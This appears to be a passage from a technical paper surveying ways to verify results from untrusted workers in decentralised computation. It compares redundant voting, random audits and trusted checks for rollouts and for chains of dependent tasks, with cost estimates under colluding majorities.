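For a computation of *n* tasks, the number of workers per task grows in proportion to log *n*. Augustine and colleagues prove that the target very probably receives the correct solution, and that honest workers do each task little more than once on average when *n* is large. They count checks separately and assume that checking takes negligible time compared with the task, which is true of some problems but may not be of rollouts. The honest worker must also be able to recognise a correct result without help, which is difficult if a tolerance for rounding would let a compressed model's output pass.

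The method also helps less with rollouts than with long chains of dependent tasks. In a chain, workers check all the intermediate results and the trusted target checks only the final one. Rollouts are independent, so each one is a final result and the target has to check them all. The coordinator could get the same protection by giving a task to one worker at a time until a rollout passes the target's check. If 60% of workers are dishonest, this would take 2.5 attempts on average. If each check takes a quarter as much computing as generating a rollout, the checks would take about 0.6 times the computing needed to generate one. With the same share of dishonest workers, a three-worker vote would accept a false result more often than a correct one.

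An attacker can still delay the network. If it raises its share of identities from 90% to 99%, the average number of attempts rises from 10 to 100, so the network could stop making progress even if it never accepts anything false.

### Agreement or a trusted check

Staab's clusters, SERENE and Goodrich's test graphs all use agreement to infer which workers are honest, so each needs an assumption about how many workers collude or how they behave. Random assignment and commitment make a vote harder to manipulate and keep workers from preparing for an audit, without checking the results themselves.

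Audits and supervised computing judge each result separately. Adding colluders can increase the work these checks require, but it can't make a false result correct. This protection fails if colluders control the auditor or if a committee decides the outcome by majority vote. Staggered copies can combine comparison between workers with a trusted check. The coordinator uses mismatches to choose which results to investigate, then uses the trusted check to determine which worker was right. Tasks on which both workers agree still need a separate random audit.
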